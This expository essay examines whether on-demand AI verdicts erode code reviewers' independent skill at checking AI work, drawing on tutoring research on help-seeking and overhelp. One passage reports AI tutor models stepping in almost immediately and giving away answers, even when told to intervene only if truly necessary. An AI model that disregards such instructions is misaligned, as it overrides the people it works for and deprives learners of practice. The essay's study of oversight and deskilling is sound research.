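# On-demand AI help, the assistance dilemma and the judgement of human overseers

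## Asking for help and checking a machine's work

On-demand help, which education researchers also call learner-controlled help, appears whenever a person asks for it, and only then. A familiar example is the hint button in tutoring software. People who study tutoring have long worried that a student who can get a hint at any moment may ask too soon, finish the exercise promptly and learn less from it.

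On-demand AI help is now available in professional work too. Reviewers, or overseers, are people who judge whether an AI system's output or action is acceptable, and many can ask another AI for its verdict before reaching their own. If unrestricted access to help holds students back, it might also weaken reviewers' ability to judge without it. But the effect might not carry over, because reviewers differ from students in relevant ways. For example, most reviewers already have the skill.

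### An engineer with a button

Suppose an engineer with fifteen years' experience reviews code for a company that takes card payments. An AI agent has written a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a reviewer reads before it joins the main program. To handle slow connections, the new code sends a charge again if the bank does not answer within two seconds. All the tests pass, but they don't cover what happens when the bank takes the money and its answer gets lost, as occasionally happens. The program then charges the customer twice. An engineer finds this fault by asking what has already happened when no answer comes, and then noticing that the requests carry no identifier that would let the bank recognise the second as a repeat.

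A button beside the code brings up a second AI's verdict. Such buttons are common. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a reviewer clicks "Request" next to the name of the site's AI, Copilot, and usually gets its comments in under 30 seconds. By default, those comments do not count towards the approvals a pull request needs, so people still make the decision.

Developers like on-demand AI help for its speed and the second opinion it gives them. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at one large software company in July and August 2026 and found that 82% had used AI for review. Of those who answered the question, 78% thought AI had made their reviews better (4% thought worse), and 68% thought it had made them faster. These are the developers' own estimates, and they seem at odds with another result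 from the same survey. Developers who used AI for review had no less trouble keeping up with the flow of pull requests, though a heavy load may be what leads people to use AI.

How much the engineer loses by asking the second AI for help depends on what she did first. If she asks straight away and it flags the double charge, the company avoids charging customers twice, but she has read a diagnosis she didn't make and got no practice at asking what happens when the reply gets lost. If the second AI passes the change, she may well pass it too, leaving customers to find the fault. If she instead works through the code for ten minutes and decides that the repeated charge looks dangerous before she asks, she loses very little, because she has made her own diagnosis and can check it against the second AI's verdict.

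An experiment from the GPT-4 period suggests that giving reviewers a verdict changes where they look. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 faults in twelve small programs and had 29 developers review them, sometimes with an AI-written review to start from. Those who had one kept 89% of its points and mostly stayed with the lines it mentioned. They found more minor faults than developers working alone, but did not find more of the serious ones. GPT-4 is long out of date, but another condition did not depend on its ability. The researchers wrote a review that listed every planted fault and presented it as the AI's. Developers who received it also stuck to the listed places, and they saved no time, because they still had to work out what each comment meant and whether it was right.

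Developers report a similar problem in their own work. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 46% said that at least half the time they worried their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. Overreliance was also the only major difficulty with AI review for which the developers reported no helpful remedy. Their worry is about the current review, though, and doing an insufficient review is different from losing the ability to do a thorough one.

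### Who decides when help comes

The alternative to on-demand help is system-regulated help, where the system or a teacher decides when to help and how much. The project page *AI-Enabled Chess Training* describes an experiment that offers a clear contrast between the two. More than 200 chess-club students practised on the same app for twelve weeks. They all received automatic alerts when a position held an important opportunity, but the alerts didn't reveal the move. One randomly chosen group also had a button that showed the best move whenever they wanted it.

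On GitHub, code reviewers have to request Copilot's comments unless someone has turned on automatic reviews. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar that compared two versions of an AI assistant, one that began with the AI's review and one in which the AI only answered questions. Developers generally preferred the first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. We can learn something about convenience from their preference, but little about skill.

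Unrequested help doesn't always reduce work, either. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) found that Meta's reviewers spent 5.5% longer looking at each change when they were shown AI-written fixes alongside the code, because they felt responsible for checking the fixes too. Meta then hid the fixes until reviewers chose to open them, and the slowdown disappeared. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* is named after the general problem in teaching of how much help to give and when to withhold it.

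With on-demand help, the person being helped has to solve that problem alone, in the middle of the task. Doing so is part of self-regulation, which involves judging one's own understanding, deciding when to seek help, and keeping up effort towards a longer-term goal. *A Review of Self-regulated Learning* (Panadero, 2017) describes the best-known model of self-regulation, by the psychologist Barry Zimmerman, as a cycle of three phases. In the forethought phase, a person analyses the task, sets goals and plans. In the performance phase, they do the task while monitoring their progress and staying focused. In the self-reflection phase, they assess the result and decide what caused it, and that explanation affects how they approach the next task.

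The engineer goes through this cycle with every pull request. She plans when she decides to spend half an hour on anything that touches payments. She monitors when she notices that she has read the same function twice without following it, and has to decide whether she is stuck or just slow. The button matters most at this moment, because being stuck and being slow feel much alike and pressing it relieves both. Afterwards she may reflect by asking why she missed what the second AI found. Pressing the button early can spoil this step too, because without her own view to compare with the AI's verdict, she can't ask why she missed something.

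What she asks for matters as well as when she asks. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) uses an older distinction between instrumental help-seeking (asking for just enough to carry on alone) and executive help-seeking (asking someone else to do the step). For example, "Which part of this change connects to the bank?" is an instrumental question, while "Is this change safe?" is an executive one. A button that returns a verdict gives her an answer only to the second question.

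### What a reviewer adds

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for some task. The overseer monitors the system and intervenes when necessary. On their account, this requires both enough control to act, such as a veto, and enough understanding to recognise when action is needed.

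The value of a second pair of eyes comes from its catching what the first pair missed, and a little arithmetic shows how much hangs on that. A fault gets past both the second AI and the engineer with probability

P(both miss) = P(AI misses) × P(engineer misses, given that the AI missed).

Suppose, with invented figures, that the second AI misses five in every 100 serious faults, and that the engineer would find four of those five if she looked for herself. One fault in 100 then gets through. If she only repeats the AI's verdict, the last term in the formula equals 1 and all five get through. Because she has signed off on the change, the company believes it has had two checks when it has had only one. The value of her check depends on how often she finds the faults that the AI missed, not on her overall rate of finding faults, and the ones the AI missed may be hard for people too.

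People and an AI suggested mostly different improvements in one comparison of code reviews. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) took 179 pull requests in which human reviewers had suggested improvements and had ChatGPT review the same code. ChatGPT made only 10% of the suggestions that the humans had made. It also raised many points that they had not, about 40% of them meaningful. The 10% figure could differ in other settings, since the comparison concerned the quality of code more than dangerous faults and a stronger model might overlap more with the humans. Still, the human and ChatGPT reviews were worth having together here because neither copied the other.

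A second AI can be a separate check in the same sense, provided that it does not miss the same problems as the first. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, one of whom gives the same prompt to two different agents and has more confidence when they agree. The agents' agreement deserves less confidence the more often they make the same mistakes. If both overlook that a bank's answer can get lost, their agreement is no evidence that the payment change is correct, and a person has to find the problem without their help.

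That requires independent checking skill, which is the ability to detect a given kind of error without the AI checker. The skill is defined for each kind of error because an engineer may be good at finding mistakes in payments but very bad at finding them in encryption.

### Performing well and having learned

The engineer's results with the button are a poor measure of this skill. Psychologists make the point more generally by distinguishing learning from performance. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) define learning as lasting changes in what a person knows or can do, which survive a period of disuse and carry over to new situations. Performance is what an observer can measure during practice or just after it. Either can improve without the other. In a classic 1930 experiment, rats that wandered a maze without reward for ten days made as many errors as rats that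 were never rewarded. When food appeared on the eleventh day, their errors dropped almost at once to the level of rats that had been finding food there all along. They had already learned the maze but had no reason to show it. Conversely, a student who crams the night before an exam gets a good mark but remembers little a month later.

AI help widens the gap between performance and learning, since part of the performance is now the AI's. In *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers often conflate the two. They cite a review of 69 studies that set out to measure how ChatGPT and similar tools affect student learning. The review reported a gain of 0.7 standard deviations in academic performance, a large effect that they think probably reflects success at the immediate task rather than learning.

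The invented figures above show how easily a loss of skill can go unnoticed. When the engineer finds four in five of the faults that the AI misses, the two of them together catch 99 faults in 100. If her skill declines until she finds only one in five, they catch 96. Her contribution has fallen by three-quarters, but the team's record has fallen by only three percentage points, which a manager could easily mistake for a temporary dip. If the company buys a better AI in the meantime, the record may even improve.

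An unaided test measures performance with the AI removed. The engineer would review pull requests containing known faults, of the sort that Tufano and colleagues planted, without the AI help button. Showing that she has lost skill also requires a score from before she had the button, or a comparable group of engineers who never had it. The test should take place some time after the practice it assesses, since what she can do an hour later may not last.

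The unaided test also distinguishes automation bias from a lack of skill, which look the same from outside. Automation bias means accepting a machine's wrong advice or missing a problem it fails to flag, and it can affect even a skilled reviewer. If the engineer approves the double charge when she has the button but catches it when she doesn't, she needs to use the button differently. If she misses it both times, changing how she uses the button won't be enough.

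### The argument in four premises

The fear about reviewers can now be put as an argument:

1. A reviewer's value depends partly on independent checking skill.
2. Effortful practice keeps that skill up.
3. People who are free to ask for help ask more than is good for the skill.
4. What holds for students holds for professional reviewers.

Therefore on-demand AI judgements gradually wear the skill away.

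The claim that the skill erodes rests on premises 2 to 4. Premise 1 is why the erosion matters, and if it is false, the skill could disappear with little harm.

Others have already argued for versions of this conclusion. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) put it most strongly in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that people who oversee fast and busy systems may over time lose the skills they need to do so. Both papers are about automation in general. The tutoring research adds the narrower claim that the problem comes partly from letting people decide when they get help. But reviewers might also lose skill when the system decides when to help them, in which case premise 3 would wrongly attribute to on-demand help a loss caused by the mere presence of the AI.

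Each premise needs different evidence. Premise 1 needs comparisons of the errors that people and AI systems catch in the same material, repeated as the systems improve. The premise includes the word "partly" because reviewers also contribute other things, such as knowing what the customer wanted. These contributions may be growing in importance, since 71% of the developers Newman and colleagues asked said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level matters like design and intent. The skill worth testing for may therefore differ from the one reviewers needed five years ago.

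Testing Premise 2 requires studies that test the same skilled people before and after a period without practice. Occupations that automated early are the natural place to look for deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice.

Premise 3 claims that people ask for help often, and that they ask too often for their own good. Usage logs can establish the first claim, but the second requires an experiment that varies access to help and then tests everyone without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports such an experiment. Participants solved logic puzzles, and some of them could click "Get AI help" during the middle phase only. This revealed the position of one object, for a deduction of 0.1 or 0.18 points depending on their group. The help was always correct, so bad advice cannot explain any difference in what participants could do afterwards.

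Premise 4 is the hardest to test, and no amount of evidence about students can settle it. The direct test would give some working reviewers the button and withhold it from others for months, then take it away from everyone and count the faults each group finds. Without that test, we have to ask which features of the student's situation cause the loss, and whether an engineer with fifteen years' experience shares them.

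## The assistance dilemma: how much help, and when

Too much help can hold a student back, but so can too little. The researchers Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven named this problem the assistance dilemma in 2007, and LearnLab, a learning-science centre in Pittsburgh, describes the costs and benefits of giving and withholding help. A student who gets no help gets good practice at working things out alone, but she may also flounder, get frustrated and waste time. A student who gets a lot of help learns things she would never have come up with herself, but she may stop paying attention, or follow every step without remembering any of it.

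Teachers have long argued about how much help to give students. Some favour direct instruction and drill, while others want students to discover things themselves. Lee and Anderson (2013), in *Student Learning*, call the controversy seemingly unending and suggest treating the two positions as ends of a continuum, each with strengths and weaknesses. Koedinger and Aleven thought the best amount of help depended on the goal of the lesson and what the student already knew. They therefore expected neither side to win, and thought researchers would have to measure the best amount separately for each kind of help. They called the problem open because nobody could yet say under what conditions a given kind of help would do good.

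### Experiments with tutoring software

Koedinger and Aleven drew their evidence from Cognitive Tutors, a family of programs that teach subjects such as algebra, geometry and programming. A Cognitive Tutor checks each step of a solution as the student enters it, responds to common errors with specific messages and offers hints on request. The software is convenient for experiments because researchers can change just one of these features for some students.

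Immediate feedback is one such feature. When a tutor for the programming language LISP pointed out errors as soon as students made them, even excellent students at Carnegie Mellon University saved time. They still had to correct the errors, but they never saw what an error would have led to. A programmer who is told immediately that her loop runs one time too many avoids half an hour of puzzling over a slightly wrong total. She also misses some practice at tracing a wrong result back to its cause, which is much of what a code reviewer does.

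In a geometry tutor, Aleven and Koedinger withheld the reason for each step and had students justify it by choosing the relevant rule from a glossary. Wylie, Koedinger and Mitamura (2009), in *Is Self-Explanation Always Better?*, cite this work as evidence that explaining helps even when students only pick a rule rather than put it in their own words. But they note that explaining takes time, so if two groups do the same number of problems, the group that explains studies for longer, and the extra time may account for some of the benefit.

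Neither experiment tested the middle ground between showing students a solution and making them find one. McLaren, Lim and Koedinger tested it in three studies of stoichiometry, the arithmetic of chemical reactions (*When Is Assistance Helpful to Learning?*, 2008). Some students only solved problems with the tutor's support. Others alternated between solving problems and studying worked examples, problems with the full solution written out. The two groups learned about equally well, but the alternating group took less time. From these studies and earlier research, McLaren and colleagues concluded that a moderate amount of help was best, but that nobody had a theory to predict which combination would work for a new subject.

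### Why help works and why it backfires

The best-known argument for giving help comes from cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s. On this theory, a beginner who struggles alone may work very hard and learn little, because working memory, which holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment, is very small. A student calculating the area of a trapezium for the first time has to keep in mind the lengths, the goal, a half-remembered formula and the things she has already tried. Even if she gets the answer, she may have had no attention left for the method, and the next trapezium will be nearly as hard. A worked example spares her the search for a solution, so she can use her working memory to understand why each step follows.

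The argument for withholding help rests on what Robert Bjork called desirable difficulties, conditions that slow a learner down during practice but improve what she remembers later. The oldest example is spreading practice over time. AFT's *Ask the Cognitive Scientist* describes how Hermann Ebbinghaus, a nineteenth-century psychologist, memorised lists of nonsense syllables. After repeating a twelve-syllable list 68 times in one day, he needed seven more repetitions the next day to recite it perfectly. When he spread his study over three days, he needed only 38 repetitions for the same result, even though he forgot some of the list between sessions, which made each session harder. Ebbinghaus was his only subject, but other researchers have since found the same effect many times.

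A difficulty is desirable only if the learner can overcome it. Productive struggle is effortful work on problems that are hard but within reach, so a student who is nowhere near a solution isn't struggling productively. The two theories therefore conflict less than they seem to, because cognitive load theory is most convincing when a student is overloaded, while desirable difficulties matter most when she could handle more.

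Koedinger likewise says that the better form of teaching often depends on whether students need a lighter load or a desirable difficulty. He notes that even spreading out practice is sometimes worse than cramming it together. But a theorist can use these two ideas to explain any result afterwards, by saying that help worked because it lightened the load or failed because it removed a desirable difficulty. The ideas don't help a teacher decide beforehand whether to give a hint.

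### When guidance stops helping

The student's prior knowledge may determine which theory applies. Expertise reversal is the finding that guidance which helps beginners can be useless or harmful to more expert students. Cognitive load theory offers an explanation. A worked example gives a beginner a method she lacks, but a student who already knows the method still has to read the example and fit it to what she was going to do anyway. Slava Kalyuga, Sweller and others demonstrated the effect in a well-known 2001 paper, *When Problem Solving Is Superior to Studying Worked Examples*.

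Wylie and colleagues found a similar pattern among 61 adults who were learning when to use "a", "an", "the" or no article in English. They randomly assigned each student to one of three versions of a tutor. In the plain version, students chose an article for each of 84 sentences. In the other two, they also had to explain each choice, either by typing a reason or picking one from a menu. Because explaining takes longer, these students got only 28 sentences, which kept the time roughly equal across the groups.

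No version was best overall. The average score for choosing articles rose from 63% to 75%, and the three groups finished within about three percentage points of each other. Oddly, students got no better at identifying the reason for an article, even if they had practised doing exactly that. (Native speakers are in much the same position, since they use articles correctly and usually can't say why.)

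The groups did differ once the researchers took account of where students started. They gave each student an efficiency score, with higher scores for more improvement in less time. Students who scored low on the initial test tended to be more efficient when they typed explanations, while those who scored high tended to be more efficient when they only practised. A pattern this strong would appear by chance about four times in 100 if starting level made no difference. Wylie and colleagues suggest that practice alone is inefficient until a learner has a reasonably high chance of getting the answer right.

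This is suggestive, but it isn't a clean test of help. Asking a student to explain guides her attention to the relevant rule, but it also gives her more work. The students who explained also practised on a third as many sentences, so the stronger students may have benefited from the extra practice rather than from the lack of prompts. *Assistance Dilemma English Articles*, a follow-up by Wylie, Mitamura and colleagues, didn't settle the matter. It compared plain practice with finished sentences for students to explain, and all 101 students improved by similar amounts whichever version they had.

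Other researchers have looked for expertise reversal and not found it. *Exploring the assistance dilemma* (McLaren, van Gog and colleagues, 2014) compared four kinds of teaching material, from worked examples to problems with no support. The worked examples took the least time and mental effort regardless of how much students knew beforehand, which surprised the researchers. Expertise reversal is therefore worth testing for in any new setting, including AI review, but it can't be assumed.

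### A formula for the right amount of help

To predict the best amount of help before trying it, researchers need to put numbers on the costs and benefits. Pavlik and Koedinger, in *Generalizing the Assistance Formula*, propose this form:

L = [P × Sb + (1 − P) × Fb] / [P × Sc + (1 − P) × Fc]

P is the student's chance of succeeding at a practice problem. Sb and Fb are how much she learns from a success and from a failure, and Sc and Fc are how long each takes. The numerator is how much she can expect to learn from one attempt, and the denominator is how long she can expect it to take, so L is the amount learned per minute. People can learn from failures too, but failures usually take longer.

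Help enters the formula through P. LearnLab's *Assistance* defines the amount of help in a lesson by how likely students are to perform well while they have it. Pavlik and Koedinger's models produce an inverted U, with the most learning at some intermediate amount of help. This requires at least one of the benefits or costs to change as help increases. If they all stayed fixed, L would either rise throughout or fall throughout as P went from 0 to 1, and the best policy would be as much help as possible or none. (The slope always has the same sign as Sb × Fc − Fb × Sc, which doesn't contain P.) A natural assumption is that students learn less from a success when more of the task was done for them.

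Some invented numbers illustrate this for a beginner and an expert who differ only in their chance of success. Suppose that a success takes four minutes and a failure takes ten. A success is worth ten points of lasting skill without help, six with a hint and two with a full answer. A failure is worth one point.

| Help | Value of a success | Beginner's chance of success | Beginner's points per minute | Expert's chance of success | Expert's points per minute |
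|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10% | 0.20 | 90% | 1.98 |
| Hint | 6 | 60% | 0.63 | 95% | 1.34 |
| Full answer | 2 | 100% | 0.50 | 100% | 0.50 |

Without help, the beginner averages (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1) / (0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 10), or 1.9 points in 9.4 minutes. She spends most of her time failing, so a hint triples her rate of learning. The same hint cuts the expert's rate by about a third, because she would probably have succeeded anyway and learns less when she succeeds with help. A real expert would have less left to learn, but reducing all her benefits in the same proportion wouldn't change which row is best for her.

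The beginner's result would reverse if a full answer were worth three points instead of two, because she would then learn 0.75 points a minute from it, more than from the hint. A designer can't tell in advance which number is right. Designers can use logs to find how often students succeed and how long they take, but they need a later unaided test to measure what a success is worth. The answer may also differ from one kind of help to another. Pavlik and Koedinger had a working model for the spacing of practice and were making progress on the mix of examples and problems, but they listed the timing of feedback among the many kinds of help that still needed a model.

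Even with more data, designers still have to decide what the help is for. Schmucker (2025) used student data to train an algorithm that chose among several kinds of help for each question, such as hints and keyword definitions. No single kind was best, and the help that most improved students' next try at the same question wasn't always the best for their performance on later questions. A designer who judged help by the next answer would therefore sometimes choose the wrong kind for learning.

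### What counts as overhelp

Overhelp is doing a step for someone that they could have done themselves with effort. Whether a message is overhelp depends on the person and the step, not its length. In one exercise from the tutor that Wylie and colleagues built, someone bought a TV yesterday, and students had to choose the article before "TV broke" in the next sentence. A student who asked for help first got a hint that the TV had already been mentioned. The next hint gave the rule, which is to use "the" for a noun already mentioned, and the last hint was to select "the".

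If the student has already noticed the earlier mention and is trying to remember the rule, the opening hint is unnecessary and perhaps annoying, but it isn't overhelp, because she has already done what it would do for her. If she hasn't noticed the earlier mention but would have on a second reading, the same hint is overhelp, even though it gives away very little.

Whether a full answer is overhelp also depends on what the student can do. If she is stuck because she has never learned the rule, telling her the rule isn't overhelp. Telling her to select "the" as well is overhelp if she could have applied the rule once she had it, but not if she couldn't.

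It may still teach her nothing, though. *Can Helping Someone Ever Be a Bad Thing?* (2024) reports two studies in which children aged seven to nine could help others solve puzzles. The helpers gave more correct answers to children who were struggling and more hints to children who were already good at the puzzles. The struggling children may have been unable to find those answers alone, so they may not have been overhelped, but they didn't learn how to do the next puzzle either. Receiving help can also make children feel incompetent, according to *The Unintended Negative Consequences of Help in Childhood*.

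The definition of overhelp needs a time limit to be useful at work. The payments engineer could find almost any fault given a free week, so "could have done" has to mean within the time the job allows. Overhelp also isn't always a mistake. An accountant who could do long division by hand gets overhelp from a calculator and loses nothing she needs. Overhelp is a problem when it replaces a step that would have exercised a skill the person has to keep.

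Other writers use "overhelping" more loosely, and there doesn't appear to be an established finding called the "overhelp effect". Skycak and Roberts, in *Overhelping*, use the word for parents and tutors who step in to stop a student from getting a problem wrong, so that the student never experiences the consequences of the error. This resembles the worry about immediate feedback in the LISP tutor. Mullen, in *From Overhelping to Underhelping*, by contrast, uses it for the manipulative use of help to deprive a less powerful person of credit for what they achieve.

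### AI teachers that don't wait

It is usually impossible to be sure that someone was overhelped, because nobody can see what they would have done without the help. Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistants Overassist*, avoided this problem by using a small language model as the student. The student first attempted each problem alone and wrote out its reasoning, so they knew which problems it would have got right. They then showed this reasoning to an AI teacher, which also had the correct solution, 50 characters (about eight or nine words) at a time. After each piece, the teacher could wait for more or send the student a message, but it could send only one. The student then continued from that point with the message in view.

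The researchers used 1,500 problems, divided equally between code debugging, mathematics and brain teasers. The student solved 43% of them alone. The four AI teachers stepped in on 90% of problems, on average only 18% of the way through the student's reasoning. GPT-5.2 stepped in on 98% of the problems that the student would have solved alone, and GPT-OSS-120B on 100%. Gemini 3 Flash stepped in less often, on 13% of such problems in mathematics and 74% in code debugging.

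Frequent help isn't necessarily excessive here, because the student would have failed on more than half of the problems. The timing is harder to defend, because the teachers rarely waited to see whether the student would succeed, although they could have read further and still sent their message later. The same models almost always left the student alone when they knew it would succeed. In another version, Teo and colleagues showed them the student's whole reasoning and whether its answer was correct before they chose whether and where to step in. They then helped on 54% of all problems, but on fewer than 3% of those the student would have solved.

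In the code debugging problems, the researchers told GPT-5.2 to step in only if truly necessary. In another version, they told it that the goal was for the student to reason independently, not just to get the right answer quickly. With either instruction, it still stepped in every time, almost immediately.

The messages also often solved much of the problem for the student. One puzzle turns the word BEETROOT into YOURSELF a letter at a time and asks what advice this represents. The solution is "be true to yourself", which is roughly how "beetroot to yourself" sounds. The student had only noted the starting word when GPT-5.2 told it to read the first and last words aloud and spelled out what it would hear. A human teacher, given the same puzzle, let the student finish its reasoning and then suggested saying the phrase out loud.

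That teacher was one of 50 people the researchers recruited online to compare human and AI teachers on 30 brain teasers. The people who saw the student's reasoning piece by piece, as the AI teachers did, stepped in 74% of the time, on average 74% of the way through the reasoning. The AI teachers stepped in 94% of the time on the same puzzles, and 24% of the way through. Almost two-thirds of the AI messages gave away the answer or came close to it, compared with about two-fifths of the human messages. The human teachers sometimes told the student only that it was on the wrong path, which the AI teachers never did.

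The human teachers also stepped in on the six puzzles that the student would have solved without help, though less often than the AI teachers (37% of the time, compared with 72%). When both groups could see in advance that the student would succeed, the human teachers still stepped in 40% of the time, while the AI teachers never did. Some of the people were only praising the student or pointing out a flaw in its reasoning, so this wasn't all overhelp. About half of the human teachers had no teaching experience, so the comparison is with ordinary people, not expert tutors.

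The experiment is much less informative about how the help affects a learner. About a quarter of the AI messages turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 5% did the reverse. The earlier help made no reliable difference when the student then tried a new problem that required the same skill. But the simulated student doesn't get bored or discouraged, and it has no lasting memory. It attempted the new problem with a record of the old one in front of it, which is more like consulting notes than having learned. Teo and colleagues acknowledge that a simulated student may not resemble a person in these respects, and that they tested only one new problem immediately afterwards.

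The evidence about the teachers is stronger, because these were real AI models that people used. GPT-5.2 also stepped in just as early with other models as students. Newer models may wait longer before helping, but the result shows that system-regulated help isn't automatically better timed than on-demand help. A help button at least lets the person control when help arrives, though the AI still largely determines how much of the answer to give away.

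## Whether people ask for help when they need it

On-demand help works well only if the person can tell when she needs help and how much she needs. If she judges badly, she will take too much help from a hint button on some steps and too little on others.

### What students did with the hint button

Aleven and Koedinger (2000) used records from a geometry tutor to test whether high-school students asked for help when they needed it. The software had a glossary of geometry rules and a button for hints on the current step, which started with general advice and became more specific with each click. Students rarely opened the glossary. They tended to wait a long time before asking for a hint and, as Razzaq and Heffernan note in *Hints* (2010), often didn't ask even after several errors. When they did ask, they tended to ignore all but the most specific hint.

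Researchers call these two failures help avoidance (not asking when stuck) and help abuse (asking for answers without trying). LearnLab's *Help abuse* describes students who click "next" too fast to read the hints, stop at the last one, and enter what it says. In one unit of the geometry tutor, 36% of students' actions were help abuse, but a student who clicks through five hints in a few seconds adds several actions to that total. Counting each burst of clicks as one action lowers the figure to 14%, which is probably closer to how often students decided to skip the thinking.

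Many students also avoided asking for help. Education Week (2011) reported on research by Ido Roll and others into how American students in 10th and 11th grade used a help button. After one error, about a quarter asked for help and three-quarters tried again. Trying again is often sensible after one error, but the split stayed much the same after further errors, when students had more reason to think another attempt would fail.

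The same student can ask for both too little help and too much, even on a single step, by giving several wrong answers and then clicking straight to the solution. Wood and Wood (1999), in *Help seeking, learning and contingent tutoring*, describe a pupil they call Max who asked an algebra tutor for help quite often, but once made 13 errors in a row. A teacher who saw only Max's requests might limit his hints, which wouldn't address the 13 errors. Penalizing students for each hint has a similar drawback, since it discourages necessary requests as well as unnecessary ones.

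*Towards Tutoring Metacognition*, by Roll, Aleven and colleagues, lists beliefs that lead some students to avoid help, such as that only weak people ask for it. A professional might hold the same belief. The software also gave students a reason to guess. It estimated their skill from their first action on each step, and a wrong answer counted no more heavily against a student than a request for a hint. A student therefore lost nothing by guessing before she asked for a hint, and might get credit for a skill she didn't have.

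### A procedure for asking well

Researchers can't count bad requests without some standard for good ones. Aleven, Roll and others wrote one as a set of rules, so that a computer could check each thing a student did against it. Koedinger, Aleven and colleagues, in *In vivo experiments on whether supporting metacognition in intelligent tutoring systems yields robust learning*, describe the version from 2006. In outline, it has a student ask herself four questions:

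1. Is this step familiar? If not, she should ask for a hint before trying it.
2. If it is familiar, do I have a clear idea of what to do? If so, she should try. If not, she should look for the rule in the glossary.
3. If my answer was wrong, do I know how to fix it? If not, she should get help. The less she knows about the step, the more closely that help should fit the problem in front of her, which means choosing a hint over the glossary.
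4. Now that I have read the help properly, do I understand it? If so, she should try the step again. If not, she should ask for the next hint.

Suppose a line crosses two parallel lines, and one of the angles between the parallel lines is 65 degrees. A student has to find the other angle between them on the same side of the crossing line. She remembers from similar diagrams that parallel lines produce equal angles, so she enters 65, which the tutor marks wrong.

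If she notices that the angle she wants is wider than a right angle, she may remember that this pair adds up to 180 degrees and correct her answer to 115. If she remembers only that there is a rule about such pairs, she should open the glossary. If she has no idea why 65 is wrong, she should ask for a hint, which might tell her to check which side of the crossing line each angle is on. If the hint makes sense to her, she should try again. Clicking straight through to the hint that gives the answer would be help abuse. Guessing 25 and then 125 would be help avoidance.

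The rules originally required students to take their time before every attempt. Aleven, McLaren and colleagues used this preliminary version in *Toward Tutoring Help Seeking* and found that 72% of students' actions were unproductive. They then noticed in the logs that students who acted quickly on steps they were good at tended to learn a lot, so they changed the rules to allow it. In a later classroom experiment, the software classed only 17% of actions as errors. The students were different, so the change in the rules may not explain the whole drop, but measured rates of poor help use clearly depend a great deal on how researchers define good use.

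The standard seems to measure something stable about students. They made much the same mix of help-seeking errors in a unit on angles as in one on scatterplots. Students who broke the rules more often tended to learn less, although Koedinger and colleagues acknowledge that this didn't hold equally well in every dataset.

All four questions require the student to judge her own knowledge, and the first is especially easy to get wrong, because a misunderstood step can feel familiar. The geometry tutor makes up for this by marking wrong answers immediately. But if the payments engineer wrongly decides that the repeated charge is safe, nothing makes her doubt it until customers complain, so she doesn't get as far as asking whether she can fix her mistake.

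### When asking went with learning

A more detailed study by Roll, Baker and colleagues, *On the Benefits of Seeking (and Avoiding) Help in Online Problem-Solving Environments*, casts doubt on the rule that students should ask for help on unfamiliar steps. It followed 38 high-school students through two months with the geometry tutor and compared what they did on each step with their success on later steps that needed the same skill. When students already had some grasp of a skill, asking for help was associated with later success. When they knew little, those who avoided help tended to do better later than those who asked for it.

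This is surprising, because cognitive load theory suggests that beginners need help most. Perhaps the hints required too much prior knowledge. A hint that names a theorem is useful to a student who half remembers it, but it may mean nothing to a student who has never understood it, and she then has little choice but to click through to the answer. She would at least learn from a wrong attempt that one idea doesn't work, and an attempt takes only a few seconds in this tutor.

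Wood and Wood found nearly the opposite. They studied 42 pupils aged 14 and 15 who learned to expand expressions like (x + n)² with a program called QUADRATIC. Pupils chose when to ask for help, and the program controlled how much they got. If a pupil succeeded after a moderately specific hint, her next hint would be vaguer. If she asked again instead, she got a more specific one, and eventually a demonstration of the step.

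Among the pupils who knew less algebra at the start, those who tended to ask for help rather than risk an error remembered more afterwards (a correlation of 0.52, after adjusting for what they already knew). Among the stronger pupils, asking had no clear relationship with learning, but those who waited longer before asking did better (a correlation of 0.59). Wood and Wood suggest that these pupils may have been using the time to explain the problem to themselves.

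The weaker pupils asked for more help overall, but they asked less often just after an error, when they probably needed it most. They asked after 11% of their errors, compared with 27% for the stronger pupils, even though they were much less likely to correct an error unaided. Useless help doesn't explain their reluctance, because once they got help, they succeeded on the next move about as often as the stronger pupils did.

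The two studies may disagree because QUADRATIC adjusted its hints to each pupil, which could have made them more useful to beginners. The studies also measured different things, and a pupil who is weak at algebra may still know how to do a particular step. Neither study can show that asking caused the later result. A student who asks may be more confused than one who tries, or more conscientious, and we can't tell which from the logs. Wood and Wood's weaker group also had only 20 pupils, so the correlation of 0.52 is a rough estimate.

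One of those 20, whom they call Hazel, asked for help continually, even on the simplest tasks, and made only one slip in the session. Most people would call this help abuse, but she eventually asked less and was among those who improved most.

### The case for letting students choose

Both students and software can misjudge when help is needed, and a badly timed hint from software interrupts someone who was about to work the problem out. Razzaq and Heffernan compared hints on request with automatic hints in a study of 72 American students aged 12 to 14. Each student worked on one algebra topic with a hint button and another with hints that appeared after every error. The researchers varied which topic came first and which kind of help went with it, and tested students on the same four questions before and after each topic.

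Students learned more with the button. Their average score rose by 14 percentage points, compared with 4 points for the automatic hints. The test had only four questions, so these gains amount to about half a question and a sixth of a question, respectively. The difference was 0.35 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.02 (almost nothing) to 0.74 (a large effect).

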